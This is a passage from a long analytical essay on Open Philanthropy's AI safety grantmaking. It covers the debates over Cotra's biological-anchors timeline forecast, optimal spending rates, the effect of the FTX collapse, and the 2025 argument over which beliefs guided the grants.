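Yudkowsky attacked the method in December 2021, in a fictional dialogue that Alexander quotes at length. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010 because computers would by then match the brain's processing power. Moravec's forecast of computing power was almost exactly right, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic, because nobody knew how the first human-level AI would turn computation into intelligence.

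Yudkowsky compared the method to a forecast based on electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently.

He also doubted that steady progress in algorithms could replace new ideas. If better algorithms only reduced the computation needed for the same results, the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He thought this absurd, and expected human-level AI to come from a method that Cotra's model did not describe.

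Karnofsky replied that the draft did not assume that today's methods would produce transformative AI. Cotra had estimated when one expensive route would become affordable, and had said that somebody might take a cheaper route first. The estimate was therefore a soft upper limit on the date, and a new method would most likely make the date earlier. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the method on the same ground, but acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out. He also said he would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if, as was happening with computation, AI improved steadily as its power use rose and had only now come close to the brain's level.

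The upper limit holds only if the expensive route works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably did not. He expected a system built like GPT-3 and scaled up to the size of a brain to plateau not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design, with decades of further work, was a strong candidate to work. Comparisons with biology could not settle their disagreement about how far existing methods could go.

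Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, defended the focus on computation in a comment that Alexander reproduces. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, and that better algorithms often appeared once there was enough computing power to test them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Cotra, said that a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation if it had used modern software, or for far less than a thousandth of the cost if it had used modern hardware.

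These figures suggest that hardware mattered more than software, but Christiano added that software matters much more if the goal is to play at a modern level, because the old programs cannot reach that level however much computation they get. Transformative AI would also be a new level of performance, so I think this second comparison is more relevant, and it supports Yudkowsky's position.

If Yudkowsky was right about new methods, funders had reason to be cautious about research on the AI systems of 2020, since it might not apply to whatever replaced them. They also had less reason to make the "opinionated" grants Cotra described and more reason to fund the training of researchers who could change direction. But Yudkowsky allowed that if human-level AI came in 2025, it might come by a route that some researchers already knew. So even on his view, a funder preparing for early AI had reason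 to pay for work on existing systems.

### Forecasts that always land thirty years ahead

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put powerful AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2052 was 32 years away. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs had ended up at the date that people find comfortable.

The record fits the rule only loosely. Moravec's forecast was 22 years ahead, as was one the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 2001. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, fitted a line to past forecasts, which implied that a forecast made in 2020 would be more than 30 years ahead. When he left out predictions later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was about 40 years away, and that several people he knew had used the same analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. He also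 thought Moravec looked good in hindsight, because most people in 1988 would have ignored the subject, and a prediction of 2010 to 2020 would be impressively close if transformative AI arrived within a few decades of it.

This shows that the method did not force a thirty-year answer, but Cotra had to make many of her own choices by judgment, and those could still have reflected the bias. Four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts gave 2062. Alexander could not tell whether this agreement was a good sign or whether everyone was settling on the same respectable date.

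A funder that accepted Platt's law would have had to reject the 2050 median, but would still have needed some distribution of dates. Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years did not depend on the anchors, so the grants based on it would still have been justified. Only grants that made sense mainly because transformative AI seemed most likely around mid-century would have lost support.

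### Too late, or too early?

Yudkowsky's third claim, that Cotra's dates were too late, had the most direct consequences for grants. He thought that AI training in 2021 resembled evolution, which tries things blindly, and that new methods would reduce the computation needed by making training more like a human childhood, in which a person learns much more from each experience. The fictional Open Philanthropy in his dialogue objects that a new method could also need more computation, since deep learning had needed far more than Moravec imagined. Alexander thought this was a strong reply. Forecasters whose dates had already passed had expected AI too soon, so Yudkowsky had to argue that this forecast was wrong in the other direction.

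His claim was hard to act on because he deliberately gave no probabilities. He feared that numbers would be worse than his intuitions and bad for people's mental health, but he admitted that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Some critics thought the forecast predicted transformative AI too early. *Concerns with BioAnchors Timelines* objected to the lifetime anchor, which gave a 22% chance that the computation already in use was enough to train a transformative model. No such model had appeared, so the post favored the evolution anchor, which had a median of 2090. In a comment on Karnofsky's reply, greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, argued that developers might have enough computation but lack the data to teach a system the hardest tasks, and might not even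 know how to measure whether the data was good enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, answered that a company spending $10 billion on one training run could spend another $1 billion on data, enough to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years. Karnofsky called the data problem one of the most compelling objections to the forecast, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still expected developers to solve it, because they would have decades and a lot of money. If greghb was right, funders had more time for work that was slow to produce results, but a possible shortage of data was hardly a reason to rule out early AI.

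Kokotajlo thought the forecast was too late, and his objection was the one a funder could most easily use. In a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared her framework to climate scientists' models. But he thought a transformative model would probably need much less computation than she had estimated. He replaced her six anchors with his own probabilities for how much computation it would need and got a median date near 2030.

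Alexander tried the spreadsheet too. He dropped the genome anchor and quadrupled the weight on the lifetime anchor, which should make the date earlier. He also cut the maximum budget to 0.1% of GDP and slowed the fall in computing prices, which should make it later. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Three people could therefore use the same framework and get medians from about 2030 to 2065, depending on their inputs. Alexander concluded that the report deserved a little weight, but its forecast was so close to what he already believed that he hardly needed to change his mind.

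He doubted that choosing between his view and Yudkowsky's mattered much for funding. He wrote that anyone with a promising research programme could get a six- or seven-figure sum, whether the work would produce results in five years or thirty. If so, funders did not have to choose between five-year and thirty-year programmes, and timelines would affect grants mainly by influencing which projects people thought of proposing.

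### How much an earlier median should have changed

Suppose a funder in 2021 considers a grant that will first reduce risk in 2030. Epoch AI put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8% on Cotra's forecast, so the work would be in time in about 92% of cases. On Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of 2030, it would be in time in only half. If the funder gives every date equal weight, moving from Cotra's forecast to Kokotajlo's cuts the grant's value by almost half, compared with work that helps at once. That would change many close decisions.

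A funder might use Cotra's forecast but care only about AI that arrives by 2036. She gave that a chance of 15% to 20%, of which about 8 points fall before 2030. The 2030 project would be in time for the other 7 to 12 points, or 47% to 60% of the cases that matter to this funder. The funder should therefore value it about as much as someone who expects AI around 2030 and gives every date equal weight.

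This supports the view that the dispute over medians mattered less than it seemed, but only for a funder who concentrated on early arrival. Open Philanthropy's staff said they gave early arrival extra weight. It is less clear whether the grants reflected this, because outside CSET and OpenAI, hardly any of the money before 2021 went to work that could plainly help within five years.

An earlier median also affects how fast to spend. Money saved until 2035 comes too late in more than half of Kokotajlo's scenarios, but in less than a fifth of Cotra's. A funder that thought Kokotajlo was right should have wanted to spend much more by the late 2020s, even if its choice of projects stayed the same.

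### How the forecast fared

In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She had posted the draft less than two years earlier.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviewed the forecast using several years of new data. Alexander thought Cotra had been right about most of the things her critics attacked. AI had improved mainly because companies built huge data centres, and progress had been fairly smooth. She had predicted fairly accurately how much companies would spend and how fast computation would become cheaper. Even the strange anchors had little effect on the forecast's accuracy, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out.

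The large error was in algorithms. Cotra had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they had become about three times as efficient each year. Alexander used John Crox's comparison of the inputs to a later model by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. More computation and better algorithms had multiplied the effective computation for training by 10.7 each year, compared with the 3.6 that Alexander attributed to Cotra and Davidson. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date was 2030.

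If algorithms in the worked example above become three times as efficient each year and nothing else changes, the medium-horizon network becomes affordable in 2032 instead of 2044. This one change moves the date from well outside the original twenty-year window to inside it.

According to Alexander, Yudkowsky was right that the forecast's dates were too late but has so far been wrong about why. No new method has replaced deep learning, and systems built on it kept improving far beyond GPT-3. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they did a growing share of the leading AI companies' own research. The economy was not growing ten times faster, so transformative AI in Cotra's sense had not arrived, but most dates under serious discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

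Cotra had warned about the input that went wrong, her estimate of progress in algorithms. She wrote in the draft that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model, and in 2021 she told Filan that it was probably the worst of her three trend estimates. But her model used a single figure for each trend in each year, so this doubt did not widen the final forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, later criticised the model as overconfident for this reason. It gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the date that Alexander considered the current median in 2026. Overconfidence about early dates mattered most to funders concerned with early AI.

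It is less clear how much of the error Cotra could have avoided in 2020. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a task as broad as transformative AI. Later research found the opposite, that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks because researchers have not yet made the easy gains. With the 16-month figure unchanged, the worked example gives a date around 2039, about five years earlier than hers and about seven years later than the date based on the 2026 figures. So the evidence Cotra had in 2020 could justify a noticeably earlier forecast, but it would not by itself have given Open Philanthropy enough reason to expect transformative AI around 2030.

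## 2021 and 2022: Was money held back, or was there too little to fund?

In 2018 Open Philanthropy chose not to increase its giving much for a while. It was already giving over $100 million a year through its main causes, and Karnofsky wrote in his review of the previous year that it could be several years or more before it tried to give much more. It would use the time to hire, improve its operations and decide how to split its money between causes, including how much to add to those with quicker results, such as criminal justice reform, and how much to reserve for long-term ones. Karnofsky tentatively expected the long-term causes to receive large sums in the end, but called them "generally less shovel-ready today", much as he had said of AI in 2016.

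Karnofsky intended the reserve for causes like AI, so it does not show that he had lost interest in them. He was betting that the money would do more good later, a bet that fails if transformative AI arrives before the money is spent. In the review, he also thought that Open Philanthropy, across all its causes, was less likely to run out of easy opportunities than he had thought a year earlier. This is some reason to doubt that good grants were scarce everywhere, but he singled out the long-term causes as harder to fund.

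### One per cent a year

By the summer of 2021, the donors' wealth had grown much faster than their giving. Benjamin Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. They were giving away about $420 million a year, which Todd put at just over 1% of the total. Later that year, in *Despite billions of extra funding* (2021), he called this rate too low even for a fairly patient donor.

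That post was mainly meant to reassure small donors that their money still mattered. On 24 November the blogger AppliedDivinityStudies published a reply, and the argument about spending rates began in the comments. Todd had suggested that donors could always give to CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines for future pandemics, and the blogger asked why Open Philanthropy didn't just fund it. Todd answered that Open Philanthropy expected to find grants 10 to 100 times as cost-effective in the coming years.

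One commenter found this highly implausible. Saving can make sense for a donor who buys malaria nets. If investments grow by 7% a year and the poorest countries by 2%, waiting a year lets the donor buy 107 nets instead of 100 and do about 5% more good. But AI safety would not become ten times easier within a few years, and private research and development in AI had grown by 27% a year since 2015. The commenter thought that giving away 1% of assets a year made sense only for someone far too confident that transformative AI was a long way off.

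The commenter's example date was 2060, also Karnofsky's median, so the complaint did not depend on short timelines. If it was right, Open Philanthropy was spending too slowly even given its own forecast.

The 1% figure (0.9% before rounding) is rough because it divides $420 million of giving by $46 billion of wealth from a different time. The giving is an early 2020 estimate based on Open Philanthropy's average for 2017 to 2019, while the wealth is from July 2021, after a boom in technology shares and cryptocurrency. The founders of FTX held $16.5 billion of that wealth, mostly in a private company whose shares they could not easily sell. Excluding their wealth raises the rate to 1.4%. For Open Philanthropy alone, with 60% of the giving and $22.5 billion of the wealth, the rate is 1.1%.

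These rates cover all causes, but Cook and Corlouer (2022) estimated a rate for AI alone in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They put Open Philanthropy's AI spending in 2021 at $80 million and assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was intended for AI, which gives a rate of at most about 2.7%. Spending was unusually high that year, however. The straight-line trend in Open Philanthropy's AI grants puts 2021 at about $59 million, which gives 2%. Open Philanthropy was therefore probably spending its AI money about twice as fast as the complaint implied, though this depends on the guess that a sixth was for AI.

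The 27% is roughly comparable with the growth in safety funding. On the same straight-line trend, Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose from about $12 million in 2016 to $59 million in 2021, an average of 37% a year. But a straight line grows by a smaller percentage each year, and by 2021 the increase was down to 19%. Cook and Corlouer guessed that spending on safety research had grown by 25% a year since 2005. So safety funding had roughly kept pace with private AI research in percentage terms, from a far smaller base. But Open Philanthropy's part of it was starting to fall behind when the commenter complained. The commenter's real worry was that safety research was progressing more slowly than AI, which neither set of figures measures.

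### What it cost to wait

Whether saving was a mistake depends on how much a donor loses by waiting. Suppose a donor in 2016 cares only about transformative AI that arrives by 2036 and thinks every year in that period equally likely. The donor can pay for work that takes five years to become useful, or invest the money at 7% and pay for the same kind of work later:

| Year of the grant | Early scenarios it is in time for | Value of $1 from 2016 | Useful work per 2016 dollar |
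|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% | $1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2021 | 50% | $1.40 | 0.70 |
| 2026 | 25% | $1.97 | 0.49 |

This donor's money loses about 7% of its value if the donor waits until 2021, and about a third if the donor waits until 2026. If most of the probability falls after 2026, as Muehlhauser's forecast suggested, waiting until 2021 makes the money more valuable. So a donor could take the 10% chance seriously and still save for a few years, but the case for saving was becoming weak by the time of the forum argument.

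The table leaves out the main reason for giving early, the growth effect that Ord described. If early grants make the field grow faster than invested money grows, a donor should not wait.

Returns could also be very different from 7%. Todd estimated that Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, had grown by about 20% a year since 2015. At that rate a dollar from 2016 becomes $2.49 by 2021, which would strongly favor waiting. But the fortune consisted largely of shares in Facebook and Asana. *Forbes* put it at $8 billion in 2015 and $25 billion in July 2021, according to 80,000 Hours, and at $8.2 billion in October 2022, according to Cook and Corlouer. Apart from what Moskovitz had given away, the gain from seven years of waiting had disappeared. Nobody could have known this in 2018, but such a concentrated fortune was risky, and Todd had warned in 2021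 that the movement's wealth was extremely volatile.

### Why good projects seemed scarce

Another commenter answered the complaint with what they called the party line, that the safety groups funders had examined and liked already had enough money, while others they had not examined might do more harm than good. On this account, funders were waiting until the field could use more money. The forum post *How to turn money into AI safety?* asked what could be done about this and repeated a similar rumour, that donors had money they would happily spend but there was a shortage of talent, training, research groups or people to vet applications.

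AI safety was harder to fund than other long-term causes because it was new. Todd compared it with biosecurity, where a donor could give money to specialists who had worked on the subject for years and had never heard of effective altruism. AI safety had no such community, so it took longer to turn money into work.

The commenter who gave the party line also tried to list ways of spending a lot of money quickly. These included paying for promising students outside the richest universities, buying equipment and engineers for academic labs, giving more to friendly groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and even buying AI companies. Only the support for individuals looked clearly worthwhile, and funders did not know enough of the right people. A doctoral student had told the commenter that the top four computer science departments did not need money, though those ranked tenth to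 twentieth could use some. It was also hard to tell which labs to help, because safety researchers disagreed about which work made AI safer and which mostly made it more capable.

Policy grants had a worse version of this problem because it was often unclear whether achieving a policy goal would help or harm. Around the end of 2020, Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" in Open Philanthropy's account of its AI governance grants.

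He illustrated the effect with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. If it otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it may now fall below the funder's standard.

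The same example is also an argument for spending on research. If a study could show in advance whether the grant would help, harm or do nothing, the funder would make it only when it helped. The expected value would return to 40 units, and the funder would save the $1 million in the other 60% of cases. The study is therefore worth at least as much as the original grant. Muehlhauser drew a similar conclusion, and much of Open Philanthropy's governance money went to research on which goals to pursue and to training people who might pursue them. Uncertainty about policy was a good reason to avoid lobbying for particular laws, but a weaker reason to save the money. It also explains less about technical research, where Muehlhauser had run into the problem less often.

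Outsiders can't easily judge how often funders turned down good projects for fear of harm, because funders rarely publish the applications they reject. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* records Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund, asking for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the previous year. He thought funders were already reaching the point where many of the projects they rejected looked harmful or unlikely to achieve much. The reply was that the most common examples were people who got only part of the money they had asked for. Partial funding is a real problem, but a much smaller one than good projects getting no money at all.

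### How fast should the money have gone?

Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate the best rate of spending. They imagined a single donor who controls all the movement's money for AI and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence goes well. Each year the donor divides spending between research, meaning the knowledge and people needed to make AI safe, and influence over those who build it. The rest of the money earns a return, M, R and I stand for the stocks of money, research and influence, and x is the yearly spending on each:

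change in M = rM − x(R) − x(I)

change in R = x(R)^0.3 − 0.03R

change in I = x(I)^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I

The return r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research goes out of date at about 3% a year, while influence fades by about a quarter a year, because AI companies rise and fall and other people compete for their attention. The factor c falls as that competition makes influence more expensive. The model combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The model averages that chance over all the dates on which AI might arrive.

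The exponent of 0.3 means that extra money quickly becomes less useful. If the donor doubles research spending for a year, the field produces only 1.23 times as much research. A fivefold increase produces 1.62 times as much, so each unit of research costs about three times as much. The assumption that the field has trouble using large sums is therefore already built into the model.

It still recommends spending faster than funders did. The first figure in each cell of the table is the average share of the money the donor should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the best plan does than spending a steady 4% a year.

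| Median date for AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5% (2%) |

The donor should spend slowly when AI is likely to come late and safety is hard, because a small effort would make little difference and it is better to save for a large one. If AI is likely to come soon, there is no time to save, so the donor should spend quickly even though success is unlikely.

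The bottom row is the closest to Open Philanthropy's beliefs, but it doesn't match them exactly. Cook and Corlouer fitted a smooth curve through a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2075, which implies about a 23% chance by 2036, somewhat higher than Cotra's or Karnofsky's estimate. Someone who shares those lower estimates should spend a little more slowly than the bottom row suggests. Even so, a spending rate of 2% or 3% looks too low, though the penalty is modest. A steady 4% does nearly as well as the best plan if safety is hard, and about a tenth worse if it is not.

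The model's roughly 40 inputs are guesses, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". He later ran the model with ranges in place of single guesses, and the best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. A commenter on the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% annual discount for catastrophes unrelated to AI was far too high, which would make the model favor spending too early. The commenter also noticed that in a second version of the model, the donor makes the greatest effort after the date when AI is most likely to arrive, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model.

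The model is least useful on the point in dispute because it assumes that extra money is equally hard to use well in every year. Cook and Corlouer admitted that funders in 2022 seemed short of projects and of people to vet them, and that seed grants could make money easier to use later. The model leaves out both the reason to wait if the capacity to use money well grows by itself and the reason to start early if it grows only when donors pay for it.

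*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a rival model and recommends saving everything while AI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then spending about 3% a year once the median arrival date is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds that the best rate stays below 5% even when AI is expected early. This advice is more cautious than Cook and Corlouer's partly because the donor in the rival model values money left over after AI arrives, while their donor has no use for it. By the rival model's standard, Open Philanthropy's rate of 2% to 2.7% for AI was close to right.

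### What the FTX money showed

Cook and Corlouer estimated the movement's wealth at $32 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. They published on 24 October 2022, and FTX collapsed the following month. They had assumed the movement had $4 billion for AI, so spending 5% a year meant $200 million. Without Bankman-Fried's money, it meant about $95 million, not far above the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent in 2021. In their model, halving the money reduces the measure of success by 31%, more than most of the reductions from spending it at the wrong speed.

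The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in about six months. That was fast for an organisation that had only just opened, though not relative to its founders' wealth. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a tenth of the fortune was for AI and estimated that the fund spent at most 1.9% of that share, a lower rate than their figure for Open Philanthropy. At the same pace, the fund would have given over $60 million in a year. That is more than the trend in Open Philanthropy's giving implied for 2021, when Open Philanthropy had already spent six years building relationships in the field.

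The Future Fund's grants are some evidence against the view that there was nothing left to fund at the end of 2021. The fund may have found projects that Open Philanthropy had missed or rejected, or the prospect of money may have led people to propose new ones. It may also have spent quickly by accepting weaker projects. The total amount granted doesn't show which of these happened most. Finding out would require tracking what the recipients produced, but the collapse interrupted many of the grants.

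The aftermath also complicates the claim that the field had enough money. A July 2023 forum post was titled *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. A commenter from FAR, an AI safety research group, wrote that it could definitely use more funding and that Open Philanthropy seemed short of people to evaluate grants. So projects could lack money while the largest funder had plenty. But Open Philanthropy could still make grants, partly because it had not spent its reserves. A donor who had followed the advice to spend faster in 2021 would have had less to give when the second-largest source of money disappeared.

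### Shortages that money could have eased

In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen. He had left Open Philanthropy by then and worked at the AI company Anthropic. According to the introduction, AI safety used to mean theorising about alignment or trying to persuade other people to care, but the situation had "reversed completely", with plenty of concrete work ready to start. Much of that change came about because researchers now had far more capable AI systems to test. Funders could do little about the earlier lack of such systems, which supports the view that there was too little to fund, at least for research that needed them.

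There may also have been too few public communication projects to fund. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI did not recall many projects for changing public opinion about AI that were ready to start in 2020. But the researcher did not claim to know whether Open Philanthropy would have funded such work, and people may not develop proposals they expect nobody to fund.

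Funders had some control over the shortage of people. In 2021 Todd thought finding one more suitable research leader, founder or grantmaker was typically worth more than an extra $3 million a year in donations, and often more than $10 million. If so, training and recruitment should have been among the best things to fund, even if they were expensive and often failed. Yet Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship took fewer students in 2021 than in its first year, although applications had more than doubled. Most applicants were probably unsuitable, and some had other funding. But at the same cost per student, forty more would have required about $9.5 million, or 0.04% of the wealth Todd attributed to Open Philanthropy and its donors.

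Some existing groups could also have used more money. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley covered only a small part of what he thought the centre could eventually spend. Open Philanthropy may have doubted that he could hire good people fast enough to use more. But it had already examined and liked the centre, so the fear of funding unvetted projects did not apply, and giving the centre more would have taken little extra staff time.

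The defence is weakest on staff time. After the collapse of FTX, a forum reader asked why Open Philanthropy was not spending more on AI, and an employee answered that the main reason was a lack of staff. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, was replying to a complaint that it had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety when he wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held this work back too much, partly because Open Philanthropy struggled to hire them. He added that when colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to fund. These statements are about later years, when the field was larger and short timelines were more common, so the shortage of ready projects before 2022 may well have been worse.

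The governance grants give a rough idea of the effect more attention could have on grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's account lists one grant in 2016 that was almost entirely for AI governance, three in 2017, three in 2018, one in 2019 (to CSET) and fourteen in 2020. Muehlhauser explained that spending varied with available staff time and especially with which opportunities staff happened to find. Some of the fourteen could not have existed much earlier, because they depended on people who had only recently taken an interest in AI. But a field does not usually grow fourteenfold in a year, so a good part of the increase probably came from more effort to find opportunities.

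People who can judge technical safety research can usually do it too, and in 2018 there were very few of them. Each one Open Philanthropy hired as a grantmaker would have been a loss to the research it wanted to fund. That is a good reason to have a small team, but not to give small grants. Open Philanthropy could also have given away more dollars per hour of staff time, as one commenter pointed out to the staff member.

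Karnofsky had named hiring as a high priority for 2018, so he saw the problem early. But he put particular effort into recruiting and training generalist research analysts, whom he described as a long-term investment. Some of them might eventually become grantmakers. A funder worried about AI in the 2020s would have benefited more from people who could start judging AI grants immediately.

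## 2025: The argument over which beliefs guided the grants

On 20 December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. People had been asking him privately about effective altruism's record, and he felt guilty about giving answers that nobody had had a chance to refute, so he invited insiders to prove him wrong. Karnofsky and several people from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded replied. They disagreed with him less about what the organisation had believed than about whether those beliefs decided its grants.

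### Who held which beliefs

Yudkowsky asked whether anyone who expected AI in less than about thirty years, or who thought "utter AI ruin" more than 10% likely, had real power over substantial funding before ChatGPT. At Open Philanthropy, the staff who recommended grants largely held that power. A commenter under *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of short posts by Luke Muehlhauser, recalled that Good Ventures almost never rejected a recommendation. The answer therefore depends mostly on what Karnofsky and a few colleagues thought.

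Karnofsky seems to meet the test on the danger of AI. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he indicated that he had held this view for most of the period in dispute. The range is very wide, and Yudkowsky did not think it was helpful to announce in an emergency. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Open Philanthropy was guided by a belief that ruin was less than 10% likely. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% may not have been typical either, since one commenter thought that most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI grants at the time put the risk higher.

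Karnofsky does not meet the test on timelines. His median of 2060 was 44 years away in 2016 and 39 years away in 2021. Yudkowsky also recalled that when the organisation's leaders disagreed with Cotra's date of 2050, they usually preferred later dates. Karnofsky's median is consistent with that.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, largely accepted Yudkowsky's description. If he had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole around 2020, he would choose a median of about thirty years and a chance of ruin of about 10%. He said he had known somewhat more than the public did. He denied that the organisation had set out to promote those beliefs, and thought it published its reports so that others could argue with them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the 2015 model for dividing work between early and late AI, agreed in the forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s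 past AI beliefs* that Yudkowsky had the direction of the beliefs right, but thought he overstated them. Cotton-Barratt had not accepted the reports' conclusions, but was glad somebody was discussing the subject in such detail.

### Why a 10% warning might do harm

Yudkowsky thinks one of the main ways Open Philanthropy did damage was by making public statements like its 10% forecast. He compares the situation to a sinking ship, where a well-dressed man says there is a 10% chance that the ship will sink within the week and that, if it does, there is a 25% chance of real harm, such as passengers having to swim to the next port.

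Multiplying those figures gives a 2.5% chance of trouble for the passengers next week. The passengers also learn that a serious person has looked into the alarm and does not think they need to hurry. They can end up calmer even though the estimate is higher than the one they started with, because they now have a respectable reason to ignore anyone more frightened.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, thought that to match Open Philanthropy, the man in the comparison would also have to be one of the main people on board preparing for the ship to sink early. Shah added that in the late 2010s the vast majority of people believed, and acted as if, human-level AI was far away, and that relative to them, Open Philanthropy was betting heavily on early arrival.

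Yudkowsky had already accepted before Shlegeris's objection that the man's guilt depends on what would have happened without him, but Yudkowsky found the answer unclear. He thought only ChatGPT had made people take the danger seriously, and that Open Philanthropy's views did strong net harm after that. By this account, the clearest damage came after November 2022, when the grants of 2015 to 2021 had already been made. He still believes the earlier statements did harm, but he offered no evidence that anyone who read the 2016 forecast became less worried.

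### Which scenarios the grants were for

Shlegeris gave the most direct answer on funding. He said that Open Philanthropy's decisions depended strongly on whether they would be good if AI came within thirty years or was more than 10% likely to end in ruin. Many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, and many also thought them more likely than Yudkowsky supposed. It seemed to him that most of the AI safety money targeted those scenarios. He thought the organisation's AI programme would have looked very different if it had done whatever was best for late and fairly safe AI.

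He distinguished how likely the staff thought a scenario was from how much it influenced them, so the 2060 median does not refute his claim.

His evidence only partly supports his claim, and he said himself that he had backed up only some of it. The document he quoted, Karnofsky's 2016 post, says the 10% estimate was important to ranking AI so highly. That is evidence of how AI ranked against other causes, but it shows little about how Open Philanthropy chose among AI grants. Daniel Dewey's 2017 talk and the page for the OpenAI grant would have been better evidence, because both connect the possibility of AI arriving early to the choice of what to fund.

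Thirty years is also an easier standard to meet than twenty. A straight line between Karnofsky's figures for 2036 and 2060 gives about a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2046, thirty years after his first forecast. Someone could plan for that whole period while giving little thought to the 10% chance that it would arrive before 2036. The payoff delays can't test the claim either, because even MIRI's theoretical research, with a delay of fifteen years, could be ready before 2046.

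Shah agreed with Shlegeris about technical research. In his experience, people nearly always want to act on the earlier and more dangerous scenarios because those are easier to influence, so a shorter median timeline would have changed few technical grants. He made no such claim about public communication, because he did not know how willing Open Philanthropy had been to fund it.

The two reports Yudkowsky named also came too late to have guided most of the money in Open Philanthropy's main AI grants. It had awarded about $107 million of the $188 million total before 2020. Cotra posted her draft in September 2020, and Carlsmith's report followed in 2021. The reports may reflect what staff already thought, as Karnofsky's account of his own median suggests.

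Karnofsky gives the most specific account. He says that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years left, or five, or three, to make sure it was taking the best opportunities in each case. If the staff did this regularly, they went well beyond Dewey's test of whether work would be useful within about twenty years, which nearly any grant could pass.

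But Karnofsky did not say what answers they reached or which grants followed. A three-year plan made in 2017 or 2018 might well have included a seat on OpenAI's board and a team of advisers close to the US government, and those two projects received about 70% of the money. However, only OpenAI's grant page, of the two, mentions AI arriving early, and hardly any of the other money before 2021 went to work that could clearly help within five years. Either the exercises produced few other good ideas, or the staff did not fund the ones they had.

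### Whether grantees told the funder what it wanted to hear

Even a funder that prepares for early AI may get poor work if researchers adjust their views to suit it. Yudkowsky imagined grantmakers who told applicants that AI was probably many years away and would not kill everyone, but offered to pay for some papers just in case. He thought such papers tended to do more harm than good. Some of the effect would come from selection, because people who agreed with the funder would be more likely to get money. The rest would come from researchers who knew, without being told, "where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each contributed.

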